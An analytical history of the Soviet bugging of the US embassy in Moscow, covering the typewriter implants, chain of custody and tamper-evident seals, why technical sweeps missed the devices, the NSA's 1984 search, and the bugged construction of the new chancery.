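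*From Pouches to Cargo*, Crawley's 2018 article on the State Department's couriers, says instead that the embassy bought the typewriters locally. This is probably a mistake, since NSA analysts had shipping dates for all sixteen machines. The difference matters because buying equipment in America would remove the risk of buying it locally, but someone could still tamper with a typewriter bought in Kentucky if it traveled unguarded.

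John Bainbridge, a State Department security engineer, recalled in an interview printed by The Foreign Service Journal (2024) that the KGB couldn't control where the typewriters went in the embassy, "so they bugged as many as they could". If Bainbridge is right, the courier rule protected most of the embassy's typewriters, and the few it missed were enough for eight years of spying. The KGB may also have passed over machines it could have reached. In 1984 nobody could tell which typewriters had travelled without a courier, because the embassy had destroyed its records, so investigators had to suspect all of them. Good records would have let them concentrate on the machines with a gap in their history.

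A *chain of custody* is unbroken, recorded control of an item from its source to its place of use. *Tamper evidence* consists of seals, coatings or packaging meant to show afterwards that someone has opened an item. Unlike guards and locks, these don't prevent access. Proving that nobody got in is harder than preventing access or detecting a break-in, because a seal can still look intact after someone has opened and skillfully restored it. An intact seal is good evidence that nobody got in only if a break-in would probably have left a mark and a competent person has looked for one.

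The Soviet government protected its own typewriters from tampering both in transit and in storage. Maneki reports that the manual typewriters it required for classified work had to travel from Moscow to its embassies in diplomatic pouches and stay in sealed containers when not in use. The KGB would have found it much harder to bug the American typewriters under these rules than under the American ones.

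### From the trailers to the embassy attic

In the spring of 1984, NSA staff spent two months preparing the replacement equipment in four trailers at the agency's headquarters. In the first trailer, they tested whether each machine worked, because the team in Moscow would have no time for repairs. A faulty machine would also have needed spare parts or a repairman, either of which would have given the KGB another opportunity to tamper with the equipment.

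In the second trailer, staff X-rayed each item, took it apart and recorded anything unusual. These records gave the NSA a *reference standard* showing how an untampered item looks, which it could compare with a suspect item. The NSA planned to bring the equipment back periodically for this comparison, which might reveal an implant even if the intruder had left no trace on the packaging. An earlier release of Maneki's history calls the replacements "signaturized equipment", which suggests that staff could also recognize each machine and would notice if someone swapped it for another.

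If a machine already contains an implant when staff X-ray it to make a reference standard, the implant becomes part of the record of how the machine should look. Staff might notice the implant if they take the machine apart, but they still need a *trusted source*, a supply of equipment, tools or people that they believe the adversary has not reached. The NSA's precautions in transit could not make the replacements' suppliers and stockrooms any more trustworthy.

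The staff then added several kinds of tamper evidence. They coated components inside the machines with a substance that would show if anyone had disturbed them. Since the coating stayed on after unpacking, it could also reveal tampering inside the embassy. They sealed the equipment in special plastic bags that, according to Maneki, nobody in the Soviet Union could replicate. This guarded against an intruder opening a package and putting the machine in a new one. Johnson adds that the boxes had sensors to detect tampering.

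The NSA put the boxes of replacement equipment in crates and wrapped the crates in burlap, which marked them as diplomatic cargo that Soviet customs could not legally inspect. This was the most direct answer to what had happened to the typewriters, because Soviet officials would no longer have lawful possession of the equipment. But a legal exemption would not stop an intelligence service that expected to escape notice, so the NSA also put microscopic markings that a forger would probably get wrong on the staples holding the burlap and on the seals of the crates' straps.

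Finally, staff loaded the crates into trailers with light sensors that recorded the date whenever someone opened the door. An intruder who could restore every seal would still have left a date in this record. The sensors would have been less useful against someone who entered on a day when the Americans had also opened the door.

The Armed Forces Courier Service took the shipment to Dover Air Force Base in Delaware. The usual crane was broken, and the flight was due to leave in three hours. The typewriters had been vulnerable when they were left waiting, so the NSA rented another crane rather than leave the equipment at Dover. Two couriers with security clearances flew with the cargo to Frankfurt, where Americans guarded it in a warehouse until it could go on to Moscow.

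In Moscow, an NSA employee set up alarms and sensors in the attic to protect equipment held there overnight, and ran the wires down to the Marine guards on the sixth floor. The old equipment had similar protection on its way back to the United States, in case the KGB tried to remove its implants before the Americans could find them.

### How easily people can defeat seals

Maneki writes that nobody interfered with the shipments "to the best of NSA's knowledge". Her source is a January 1985 evaluation by the NSA division that had done much of the packing and then led the search for bugs. The KGB may never have tried to get into the crates, may have tried and failed, or may have succeeded without leaving a mark that the division recognized. The guards and couriers make the last possibility less likely, but beyond them, the NSA was relying on the seals themselves for evidence that nobody had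 defeated them.

Much about those seals is still secret, but researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, have tested many others. Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, examined 94 designs, including adhesive tapes, metal cables, bolts and a few electronic devices. Most were in wide use, some for critical purposes. To defeat a seal, the researchers had to reach what it protected without leaving evidence that the usual inspection for that seal would detect. They demonstrated 132 attacks, between one and three on each design, and defeated all 94 using only tools and supplies that the public can buy and one person can carry.

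| | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one well-practiced person | 3 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 125 minutes |
| Estimated cost of a single attack | $0.15 | $56 | $750 |

The slowest attack accounts for almost a minute of the average time. The other 131 averaged about 3.4 minutes. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. The correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was only 0.08, and each extra dollar added less than a second.

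These results don't show that the KGB could have opened the NSA's crates in four minutes. The times exclude devising and practicing the attacks, and the researchers could study each seal at leisure. The KGB would have had to work on unfamiliar seals near American guards, then get past inspectors who knew the seals' microscopic markings. The researchers thought that small, cheap changes would make most of the seals much harder to defeat, and that inspectors would catch far more tampering if they knew which attacks were likely.

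The results do undermine confidence based only on a seal being special or expensive. Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, warns that every seal can be defeated and that makers and users typically overestimate how hard theirs are to defeat. The NSA's claim about its plastic bags may well be an example of this error. Even if the claim was true, it ruled out only a counterfeit bag. *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006), a Los Alamos National Laboratory presentation on testing seals, points out that an intruder can also open the original seal and close it again.

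The best defense of the NSA's conclusion is that an intruder had to get past several measures. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory stressed that one defeatable seal does not mean a whole security program has failed. If an intruder has an even chance of getting past each of five measures unnoticed, and the chances are independent, he will get past all five only once in 32 attempts on average. But if one careless inspector checks all five, they may fail together, and his chance could be much closer to one in two. The NSA's mixture was better than five similar seals because fooling a light sensor takes different skills from copying a marked staple or hiding an implant from an X-ray.

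Seals often fail at inspection, and elections provide unusually open evidence of this. *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Schneier, 2011) reproduces a summary of a study by the computer scientist Andrew Appel, who found that the effectiveness of seals depends on how people apply and inspect them. New Jersey poll workers were supposed to write down the serial number of the seal on each ballot cartridge, but they forgot about half the time, according to *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*, Appel's account on Princeton CITP's technology-policy blog. Without the number, nobody can tell the original seal from another of the same kind.

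Training helps, but even specialists find some seals hard to check. Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals* quotes Avi Rubin, a computer security expert who experimented with the tape used on voting machines. He thought he could tell whether someone had peeled it off, but only "with great effort and concentration". He did not see election judges taking that much care.

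### When the custodian is the weak point

The NSA had a similar problem with its own customers. In the spring of 1984, while its staff were packing equipment for Moscow, an NSA chemist visited the Navy ship USS Mount Whitney. She asked the man in charge of the ship's cipher keys where he stored them. He showed her the plastic bags in which a tamper-proof canister had arrived and said they were great for storing fish bait. He had also taken all the keys out of the canister instead of only the one needed that day. The chemist blamed these mistakes on the NSA's practice of supplying such products without teaching people how to use them.

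A disloyal custodian is more dangerous than an untrained one, because he can give the adversary time alone with the item and then vouch for it. According to DVIDS, the American military's media service, an army sergeant spying for the KGB moved in the early 1960s to the Armed Forces Courier Station at Orly, near Paris. During his shifts there, he handed packets of secret documents to Soviet officers, who photographed them at the Soviet embassy, resealed the envelopes without leaving a trace and brought them back before he went off duty. The seals had not revealed the tampering when his wife exposed him in 1964.

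Security at the Moscow embassy also depended heavily on individual guards. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the embassy's alarm system relied on the attention and honesty of a single Marine at the main guard post. In 1987, the committee presumed that equipment in the embassy was compromised because Marines might have let Soviet agents in. That equipment would have included machines that the NSA had coated, sealed, guarded and carried down from the attic three years earlier. The State Department, the CIA and the NSA began to work out what it would cost to remove, replace and analyze equipment again.

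A chain of custody therefore has to continue for as long as a machine is in use. The guards on the aircraft and the seals that staff cut open on delivery protected the machines only until they arrived, not from an intruder in 1986. Anyone who still had the coatings and reference standards could check a suspect machine against its own record from 1984, which was impossible for the old typewriters.

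### Changes after 1984

The State Department spent part of a $35 million appropriation on safer ways of buying, storing, transporting, installing and repairing typewriters and other embassy equipment. For the 1988 budget year, it requested another $15 million to protect office equipment from purchase through repair. Practice in Moscow improved more slowly. In December 1985, the Senate committee's staff found that the embassy was storing a new alarm system for its secure areas in a space that was not secure. A year later, equipment was still going into a poorly protected warehouse.

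In 1988 the State Department built a facility to inspect and pack all its plaintext devices before they went overseas. According to Maneki, many people believe the department now protects unclassified equipment in transit better than any of the intelligence agencies. She bases this on a single interview, but the praise is more credible because it appears in an NSA history that criticizes the department elsewhere.

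The department's couriers took on much of the new work. Crawley writes that after the typewriter discovery they began carrying equipment the government had bought and tested in the United States to every post where staff might handle sensitive information. By 2018 they aimed to have two Americans with security clearances at every stage. One watches and counts the pouches as they are loaded and stays until the aircraft leaves. The courier flies with the pouches in case the aircraft is diverted, and another escort meets them on landing. The couriers are proud of never having lost a pouch in a century, but someone could have opened a pouch that still arrived.

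The NSA began working on tamper evidence in the late 1970s with an expert from the CIA, but in 1984 its program was still small compared with the CIA's. The typewriter implants and the 1985 arrest of John Walker, a former Navy man who had sold cipher keys to the Soviets, made customers more willing to use anti-tamper products. Better seals would have done little to stop Walker, because his job entitled him to handle the keys he copied. NSA technicians invented holographic and prism labels that an adversary could not easily duplicate after removing them. In 1986 the agency set up a center whose duties included securing equipment during manufacture. In May 1989 the NSA combined its anti-tamper programs in a single division, with a branch to train the people who would use the products.

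Despite these changes, the agencies struggled to cooperate. Johnson's NSA history describes a plan for a joint center of 76 people, costing just over $28 million a year, to monitor embassy security and develop new protections. The National Security Council supported it, but the State Department opposed it and the plan was abandoned. When congressional committees threatened to reorganize the agencies' technical security teams, the agencies formed a joint group to avoid this, but they still found it hard to share information. This is a particular problem when a chain of custody passes through several agencies, because whoever receives a crate has to know which seals it left with and what a damaged one looks like.

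The department also had to worry about its own headquarters in Washington, at the start of the chain. Bainbridge recalled that the department discovered an attack there while he was its director of security technology. He asked why anyone would bother to attack embassies abroad if they had already compromised the building that ran them. The department has routinely sent inspection teams through its headquarters ever since.

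## Why inspections missed the implants and what finally found them

During the eight years in which staff at the Moscow embassy used bugged typewriters, American security teams repeatedly searched its rooms and equipment for hidden listening devices. These searches, called *technical sweeps*, never found a typewriter implant. Macmillan's *Our Spies Are Dying*, the opening chapter of a 2019 book by former NSA research director Eric Haseltine, describes the top three floors as "constantly swept for surveillance devices". According to a review of Haseltine's book on the blog Mal Warwick on Books, the CIA insisted that the embassy had no bugs because repeated searches had detected none.

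How much a clean result proves depends on how likely the search was to find an implant if there was one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the odds that a typewriter is bugged after a clean search. They equal the odds before the search, multiplied by the chance that a bugged typewriter would pass and divided by the chance that an untampered one would.

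Suppose an official thinks a particular typewriter has a 20 percent chance of being bugged, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that the test never raises a false alarm.

| Share of implants the test catches | Odds after a clean result | Chance that the typewriter is bugged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 50% | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 1 to 80 | 1.2% |

If a test cannot detect a given design, clean results do not change the odds that the design is present, however often the test is repeated. Officials seldom know whether a test can detect the adversary's latest design. Suppose this official thinks it equally likely that the test detects 95 percent of such implants and that it detects none. One clean result lowers the chance that the typewriter is bugged from 20 percent to 11.6 percent. Nine more lower it only to 11.1 percent, because the main remaining doubt is whether the test works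 at all. The CIA's argument gave too much weight to repetition, when a different kind of test would have been worth much more than another sweep.

Contrary to what the 1987 press report on the embassy implied, a clean inspection can't increase suspicion unless a bugged embassy is more likely to pass than an untampered one.

### How the implant escaped the sweeps

Much of the sweep teams' equipment dated from the 1950s, according to Maneki. They used spectrum analyzers, which display the strength of radio signals at different frequencies and are well suited to finding a microphone that transmits continuously. But the implant's bursts were too short for the older analyzers to register.

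Each burst carried only 32 bits (eight characters of four bits each), so it was probably brief and hard to detect. Nobody has published the transmission speed, but at an assumed 3,200 bits a second, a burst would last a hundredth of a second. If a fast typist triggered one every two seconds, the transmitter would be silent 99.5 percent of the time while she typed and all of the time when she stopped.

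Newer analyzers had memory and could add up the energy they received over time. Maneki thinks they might have detected the implant, but only with some luck, because the typewriter and the implant both had to be on and the operator had to have tuned the analyzer to the right frequency range.

Even an operator who saw a burst might have taken it for something else. The Soviets chose frequencies near television stations, a technique called "snuggling", in which a weak signal is placed close to a strong, legitimate one. According to Crypto Museum, a brief, weak burst there would hardly stand out. An American operator in Moscow would have expected activity at those frequencies.

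The Soviets could also switch the implants off by remote control whenever inspectors were around. So many Soviet nationals worked at the embassy that a visiting team was unlikely to go unnoticed. Bezjian had avoided notice in 1952 by posing as a house guest, but a team that swept the same floors regularly could hardly do the same.

Nonlinear junction detectors can find bugs that are not transmitting. They send out a radio signal and pick up echoes at multiples of its frequency, known as harmonics, which transistors and diodes produce even without power. But the Soviets had designed the implant to filter out harmonics, and Maneki infers from this that they knew the Americans used such detectors.

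A detector may find nearly every bug its makers try it on and still miss one built by somebody who owns the same detector. Its success rate against old or captured devices is therefore a poor guide to whether it will find a capable adversary's next design.

Inspectors would also have missed the implant if they had looked inside the typewriter. An NSA engineer who examined the hollow bar told the agency's historians that it looked like a single piece of metal and that he could not see how to open it. Crypto Museum thinks a trained IBM repairman could not have told it from the original. Only an X-ray would have shown what the bar contained, whether or not the implant was transmitting.

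### Two clues from 1978

In May 1978, embassy staff discovered an antenna hidden in a chimney beside a Soviet apartment building. Accounts differ on what led them to it. Macrakis's review in The Strategy Bridge mentions odd scraping sounds from the chimney, while according to a CBS transcript in the CIA's public files, the antenna was found during the cleanup after a fire.

The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1978) describes an antenna that the staff found at about the top of the seventh floor. The antenna resembled the ones Soviet households used for television. It fed a white box that the staff thought was a preamplifier, and cables ran down the shaft into the basement of the Soviet building. A preamplifier strengthens weak incoming signals, so the antenna was probably for receiving signals.

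The cables led to a tunnel fitted with trip wires. In another State Department telegram, Jack Matlock, who was in charge of the embassy at the time, asked permission to pull some of the equipment out of the Soviet end that night so his technicians could work out the system's "purpose and characteristics". He acknowledged that a trip wire might set off explosives or gas, but wrote that if it were his decision, "I would give it a try." The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1978) forbade the staff to break through any barriers and asked whether the tunnel or equipment showed signs of recent use.

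The Soviets were still interested in the chimney. On 21 June, according to a later State Department telegram, embassy staff heard what sounded like jackhammers behind the base of the shaft and suspected that someone was breaking in from the building next door. The noise stopped once the Soviets learned that the Americans had noticed. The same day, the Soviet agency that provided services to diplomats demanded that the embassy restore the chimney to its original condition.

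American intelligence did not work out what the antenna was for until it found the typewriter implants. Crypto Museum reports that the antenna was sized for 60 and 90 megahertz, two of the three bands in which the implants transmitted. Charles Gandy, an NSA engineer who visited Moscow in 1978, recorded short clicks and pops whose source he could not identify. The Americans therefore had a receiving antenna, its frequencies and some unexplained bursts six years before they found a transmitter.

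The connection between the antenna and the implants is still an inference, though it looks obvious in hindsight. The matching frequencies are good evidence for it, and so is the short range of the early battery-powered implants, which would have needed a receiver nearby. But the KGB might also have used television frequencies for other bugs, since they would have hidden a microphone's signal just as well. Either way, an antenna for receiving signals from inside the embassy was a reason to search for transmitters there, including in places where nobody had looked before.

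Bainbridge, who searched the chimney for the State Department, thinks the antenna was part of the attack on the typewriters. "And we didn't understand it for six years," he recalled in The Foreign Service Journal. He feared that the Soviets had at some point realized they could turn the devices back on, which implies that they had turned them off after the discovery. A shutdown would fit the gap in known deliveries to Moscow between November 1977 and February 1982.

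The second clue was in the typewriters, some of which a technician examined in 1978. He reasoned that a bug would need electricity and that installing one would mean modifying the typewriter's power supply, so he X-rayed only the motor, the switch and the capacitor that helps the motor start. Maneki explains that the technician found nothing because the implants of the time ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged.

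Her own dates complicate this explanation. Of the four bugged typewriters that had gone to Moscow by then, three had bugs that ran on batteries, but the bug in the fourth, shipped in November 1977, ran on mains power. The technician may not have examined that typewriter, or he may have overlooked a change to it. This early version of the bug may also have drawn its power without a visible change to the switch. Nobody has published a list of the machines he checked.

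His assumption was sensible, since the mains is the most convenient power source for a device that must work for years. His mistake was to choose which parts of the machine to inspect based on one guess about the design. If he reported that he had examined the typewriters and found no bugs, he presented a search of three components as a search of the whole machine. An X-ray of the keyboard would have revealed the electronics in the bar, whatever powered them.

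### Gandy and his doubters

In *The Spy in Moscow Station*, which draws heavily on interviews with Gandy, Haseltine blames the long delay on officials who refused to believe him. In 1977 the KGB arrested two Soviet officials who were spying for the CIA, Aleksandr Ogorodnik and Anatoly Filatov. Gus Hathaway, the head of the CIA's Moscow station, wanted to know how the KGB had caught them. Haseltine lists several possibilities in the first chapter, including a traitor at CIA headquarters, broken codes and careless work by CIA officers, but writes that the embassy "seemed like the best bet". Hathaway therefore asked the NSA, a rival agency, to send Gandy.

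Gandy pointed to the chimney, the Soviet staff and the microwaves the Soviets were beaming at the embassy. CIA officials replied that the microwaves were meant to jam American communications. Gandy thought their frequency was much too high for that and suspected they were used to communicate with bugs. According to Macrakis, the CIA assumed that Soviet technology was too backward for such devices. *The Crazy Story of How Soviet Russia Bugged an American Embassy's Typewriters* (l33tdawg, 2020), a reposted column by a friend of both Gandy and Haseltine, recounts that the CIA once sent Gandy a "cease and desist" letter.

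Paul Kolbe, a former CIA officer who served in the Soviet Union, reviewed the book for The Cipher Brief and called it the sound of "an axe being ground". His main objection is that human spies expose intelligence operations far more often than bugs do. He writes that the arrests that brought Gandy to Moscow had separate, well-documented causes, and that to protect its informers, the KGB encouraged the CIA to blame bugs or bad technique. Macrakis supports him on this point, noting that a Czech translator, Karl Koecher, had betrayed Ogorodnik. Kolbe also finds some of Gandy's Moscow stories implausible, including one in which a man dressed as an old woman accosted him on a shopping trip.

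Haseltine and Kolbe disagree less about the typewriters than their tone suggests. Haseltine is right that the embassy was bugged and that skeptical officials underestimated the KGB. Kolbe accepts that Gandy was "certainly right" in some respects and met real resistance. But Kolbe is probably right that the implants did not lead the KGB to the CIA's agents. If traitors exposed those agents, their arrests were poor evidence of bugs, and Gandy's correct conclusion rested partly on that evidence.

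The antenna and the bursts were better evidence, because neither depended on who had betrayed whom. Gandy's critics could fairly point out that he had come home in 1978 without finding a transmitter, but the failure of the sweeps to find one was not a fair objection, since a sweep that misses a well-hidden transmitter gives the same result as one in a clean building. The discovery in 1984 did not prove all of Gandy's theories. The implants had their own power, and nobody has published how the Soviets switched them on and off, so the purpose of the microwaves remained uncertain.

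Kolbe adds that nobody would have found the implants without the French discovery. This is probably true, but it is awkward for the CIA's defenders, because the discovery mattered by showing that the KGB could build such devices. The doubters had refused to accept this for years, despite clues from the Americans' own chimney. The French discovery did not show the NSA where to look in a typewriter.

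### The search of the returned equipment

By the summer of 1984 the NSA could examine the embassy's equipment without a KGB officer switching anything off. About 25 people examined the cipher equipment in laboratories and most of the rest in trailers. The head of the division in charge kept the team small because he feared that people would overlook something if they got in each other's way.

Technicians inspected each item by eye, X-rayed it and compared the X-rays with a reference standard for that kind of machine. They needed the comparison because electronic equipment is full of coils, capacitors and circuits, and they could recognize an extra one only if they knew how many there should be. To take an X-ray, a technician pointed a portable machine at the floor and put a sheet of film under the item.

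The team used more than 10,000 sheets of X-ray film. Maneki reports that Polaroid was making only about 3,000 a year, and one analyst had been discouraging wide use of X-rays because the NSA was having trouble getting more film. If the team had saved the film for the cipher machines, the X-rays would have missed the implants, since none were in those machines.

The team started with the cipher machines. According to Crypto Museum, it removed and X-rayed every circuit board in them, although they had stood in a shielded room under Marine guard and were unlikely to contain bugs. It checked the typewriters later, although they had been much easier for the KGB to reach. Putting a machine's value ahead of the adversary's opportunity to tamper with it was defensible, because a bugged cipher machine would have been an emergency, but it delayed the discovery of the implants.

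Deeley, who had led the planning, was impatient. He replaced the project's managers partway through and offered $5,000 to whoever found a bug. Michael Arneson, a technician who often worked alone in a trailer at night and on weekends, took a typewriter apart to see where someone could hide a bug. He then planned his X-rays around those places to take fewer and get clearer pictures. Macrakis, following Haseltine, says Arneson had a hunch that typewriters were the most likely place for a bug. Maneki says only that Arneson and his colleagues reached the typewriters after finishing with the cipher equipment.

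On the evening of Monday, 23 July, Arneson noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a Selectric. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw a mass of circuits in the keyboard area. Nobody else was in the trailer, and the project was too secret to mention even to his wife, who also worked for the NSA, so he waited until morning to tell anyone.

His colleagues argued at first over whether he had found a bug, because some typewriters had electronic memory that might have explained the additional circuits. The location of the circuits persuaded them that he had. A manufacturer might add memory, but it had no reason to pack so many circuits inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine. An X-ray could reveal that this typewriter differed from the standard, but someone still had to decide whether the difference had an innocent explanation.

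The coil was in the power supply, where the technician in 1978 had looked. Looking there worked in 1984 because most of the later implants in Moscow used mains power. If Arneson had been examining a machine with a battery-powered implant, he would have found no extra coil and would have had to notice the bar itself.

Arneson told the NSA's historians that he had no special talent and had found the bug by luck. He said he could easily have missed it after so many hours of looking at X-rays. He was probably right about that one X-ray, but the shipment held six bugged typewriters, so the team had several chances. If examiners had a one-in-five chance of noticing each implant, independently of the others, they would have had a 74 percent chance of finding at least one. If they had a one-in-two chance of noticing each, that figure would have been over 98 percent. These rates are only illustrations,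 but they suggest that the decision to X-ray every typewriter mattered more than Arneson's luck.

### From one implant to sixteen

Managers considered hiring a contractor to find out how the implant worked, but some of the NSA's engineers insisted they could do it themselves, and the managers agreed. One group studied how the device operated while another removed its circuit boards and measured what it transmitted. Together, the groups drew diagrams of its logic.

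The work gave inspectors a list of things to look for. Every bugged typewriter had the altered bar and magnet-tipped arms, but only some had the modified power switch. If the NSA had told inspectors to look only for Arneson's extra coil, they would probably have missed at least three of the ten bugged typewriters still in use, because the bugs in all three Leningrad typewriters ran on batteries.

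The NSA-trained staff found all ten, including some that years of sweeps had missed. The implants had not changed, but the inspectors now knew where to point an X-ray machine and what the picture should look like. In principle, they could have checked the arms with a compass, though Maneki mentions no such test.

Knowing the implant's design also made clean results more informative. If trained inspectors X-rayed the keyboards of an embassy's typewriters and saw ordinary bars, that was strong evidence against this implant, but much weaker evidence against a device of another design, like the one the ally had found in different equipment. The NSA later investigated American embassies around the world. Crypto Museum thinks it very likely that the Soviets bugged Selectrics at other embassies too, but has seen no evidence of it.

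Finding every implant is much harder than finding one. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching each implant, independently of the others, and an embassy had thirteen, as Moscow did, their chance of catching them all would be 0.95^13, or about 51 percent. They would miss at least one nearly half the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding all thirteen, they would need a 99.6 percent chance of catching each one.

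A second inspection with the same success rate would raise the chance of finding all thirteen to about 97 percent, if it did not tend to miss the same machines as the first. So X-raying a typewriter and then opening it to test the arms for magnets would be better than X-raying it twice.

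## How listening devices were built into the new embassy

The NSA could ship suspect typewriters home and take them apart, but it could not do this with a column in the new chancery. Drilling into a column to look for a bug may weaken it, and to replace it, builders first have to support or remove everything that rests on it.

The Los Angeles Times' *The Spying Game Returns With an Old-Fashioned Bug* recounts that in 1964 the Americans discovered 40 microphones in a wall of their existing embassy. Technicians could dig these out because they were separate objects. Two years later, the NSA warned that the planned chancery might be harder to deal with. Johnson quotes its memorandum, which predicted that the Soviets would tamper with both the materials and the construction, and that "some of the fixes can only be found by extensive destruction". The NSA advised using American materials and workers,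 but the State Department did not do so.

### How the United States gave up control of construction

The agreement on embassy sites, signed in May 1969, gave the two governments 120 days to settle how they would build, but they took more than three years. Under the compromise they reached in 1972, according to Time magazine, each country would finish the interior of its own embassy, but the host country would be responsible for the main construction. American intelligence agencies objected to letting the Soviets build the walls, but President Nixon, who wanted better relations with Moscow, told the State Department to accept.

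The State Department's attitude is less clear. The Seattle Times' *U.S. Embassy In Moscow An 'Eight-Story Microphone'* (1990) reports that the department objected to the terms and that Walter Stoessel, an assistant secretary of state, signed them under protest. But *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (Hyde, 1990), a statement by the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, lists three arguments for Soviet labor from the department's internal documents: Soviet workers might be cheaper, they had built all the other foreign embassies in Moscow, and if Americans built in Moscow, the Soviets could bring their own workers, possibly including spies, to Washington.

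Soviet workers in Washington were a real danger, but the department seems to have given them more weight than Soviet workers inside its own buildings. The precedent of the other embassies was not reassuring, because the KGB had had the same opportunity there. The two accounts are compatible, because officials often have to justify decisions they opposed.

In March 1977 the State Department let the Soviets start building in Washington, although its own officers had stressed that the Moscow and Washington projects should keep pace. By the time the department had a contract for the Moscow embassy in 1979, the Soviet apartments in Washington were almost finished, and it let Soviet diplomats move in. Hyde argues that this left the Americans little leverage when the Soviets did not keep to the contract.

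Stansfield Turner, President Carter's CIA director, told Time that he had wanted only American citizens to build the embassy and had wanted them to take lie-detector tests when they came home. He said Carter approved the idea but the State and Defense Departments blocked it.

### Columns cast where no American could watch

American architects had chosen the building's form and structural system, but the 1979 contract gave the detailed structural design to a Soviet state company. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report to Congress on the Structural Assessment of the New U.S. Embassy* (1987), a safety study that did not consider bugging, explains how the parts fitted together. Soviet plants cast the concrete columns in sections one story high and 16 inches square. At the site, workers stacked the sections, welded together the steel bars projecting from their ends and filled the joints with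 grout. Beams rested on brackets that were part of the columns, and concrete floor planks rested on the beams. The only structural material not made in the Soviet Union was the exterior facing brick.

The Soviets cast the new embassy's concrete columns and beams away from the site, which gave the KGB time alone with them, as it probably had with the typewriters. Concrete also hid devices better than a typewriter, because a device placed in the mold before pouring would leave no seam or screw for an inspector to notice. According to The Seattle Times, American officials asked to visit the casting site but were refused.

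In 1987, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared American and Soviet precautions. The Americans it counted were Seabees, members of the Navy's construction force.

| | Soviet embassy in Washington | American embassy in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | About 30 Soviets watched about 100 American workers | 20 to 30 Seabees watched 600 to 800 Soviet workers |
| Concrete | Poured on site | Cast off site by the Soviets, with no American supervision |
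| Blueprints | Showed rooms only as "office area"; changed without warning during bidding | Named almost every office |
| Inspection | Soviets checked all materials and often stopped work over doubts | Less exacting, and not allowed to slow construction |
| Control of workers | Badges and a fixed daily schedule | No effective system |
| Surveillance | Tight perimeter and many cameras | Sensors and cameras, which "mishaps" quickly disabled |

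Each Soviet supervisor had three or four workers to watch, while each Seabee had between 20 and 40. Hyde describes even thinner American supervision. He says the contract allowed the State Department only nine supervisors on site, and sometimes only five were there, but he may have been counting the department's construction managers and not the Seabees.

Casting the concrete parts off site mattered more than the number of guards. Even with a Seabee for every worker on site, the Americans would have seen the columns only after they arrived finished on trucks. More guards could have helped with work done on site, such as laying bricks and filling joints. The blueprints made the problem worse, because the KGB learned from them which rooms were worth bugging before it cast the parts for them. The American contractor had also employed a Soviet émigré as a design engineer. He returned to the Soviet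 Union shortly after the project was completed, and investigators could not establish whether he had worked for the KGB.

The committee did not claim that the Soviet precautions had kept American bugs out of the Washington embassy. *The Art of High-Tech Snooping* reports that Soviet officials had displayed devices they said the United States had planted in their missions.

### The plan to remove the bugs later

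American officials expected the Soviets to bug the building, and the Senate committee writes that the intelligence agencies believed they could neutralize any bugs they found. A State Department official told The Seattle Times that a committee headed by the CIA had decided to let the Soviets build, then throw them out and spend three months removing the bugs, a plan he called "so naive."

The CIA declined to comment, and the official had an obvious interest in blaming another agency. Others said the intelligence agencies had given warnings, and the State Department ignored them because it wanted its new offices and did not want a quarrel with Moscow. Hyde thought both were probably at fault.

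James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, investigated the building for the State Department. He told a Senate committee in 1987 that the Soviets had once been far enough behind in technology for Americans to detect and neutralize their devices, and that the planners had mistakenly assumed this was still true. The Great Seal bug, which several searches missed, should have made the planners doubt that Americans had ever been able to find Soviet devices reliably.

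But better detectors alone would not have saved the plan, because the searchers also had to tell devices from harmless objects, remove the devices without damaging the building and know when they had found them all. Removal should have worried the planners most, because they could have foreseen the difficulty without knowing anything about Soviet electronics. They knew the Soviets were casting the columns that would hold up the building. The State Department official admitted that nobody had realized taking out all the bugs would undermine the structure.

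### Sheymov's warning

Victor Sheymov, a KGB major who specialized in communications security, defected in May 1980, when the CIA smuggled him out of Moscow with his wife and child. He told The Seattle Times that he had warned his CIA debriefers shortly afterwards that "you won't have a single secret in the building". He knew the general plan but not all the details. A KGB-controlled enterprise, with a factory in Moscow and a concrete plant on the outskirts, was to make the columns and beams. Technicians would tunnel to the foundations and drill up through the walls, making channels for later sending microphones and even video devices to the top floors. The KGB would also bug furniture and office equipment whenever it had the chance.

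If he was right, a single search could not have made the building safe, because the KGB could have used the channels to install new devices after the Americans removed the old ones.

Sheymov made his warning public only in 1990, after newspapers had described many of the bugs, so hindsight may have made his account more precise. The government had never officially disclosed the warning. Hyde's version is not independent, because it cites the same newspaper story, but Hyde had spent considerable time investigating the affair and accepted that the warning was real. The main point does not depend on Sheymov, because the Senate committee had already written in 1987 that there were "clear warnings as early as 1979".

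The date matters because the building went up quickly. When Sheymov arrived, workers were still digging and driving piles, so the United States could have started again at little cost. The structural frame was in place by June 1982. The intelligence agencies found their own signs of bugging that same year, probably too late to keep bugged columns out of the building. Stopping construction then would still have kept the KGB from bugging the outer walls, which workers did not substantially complete until November 1983.

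Construction continued for three more years. One official told The Seattle Times that because nobody understood what the KGB was doing, there was "a premium on not doing anything until you know what's going on". But while the Americans waited, the Soviets kept adding to the structure that the Americans would later have to search. The Americans could have studied the columns just as well after sending the workers home.

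According to Hyde, evidence from tests in 1985 finally persuaded officials to stop construction. That August they locked out the Soviet workers, who had almost finished their part of the job.

### What the searchers found

The main search began only then. The Senate committee describes teams working around the clock in silence, in case some of the bugs were active, and often in the cold and dark because the unfinished building had unreliable heat and power. The committee confirmed that the teams had found surveillance devices throughout the structure, but kept the details classified. Vadim Bakatin, the head of the KGB, later confirmed the operation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he gave the American ambassador a file of plans and a case of devices in December 1991.

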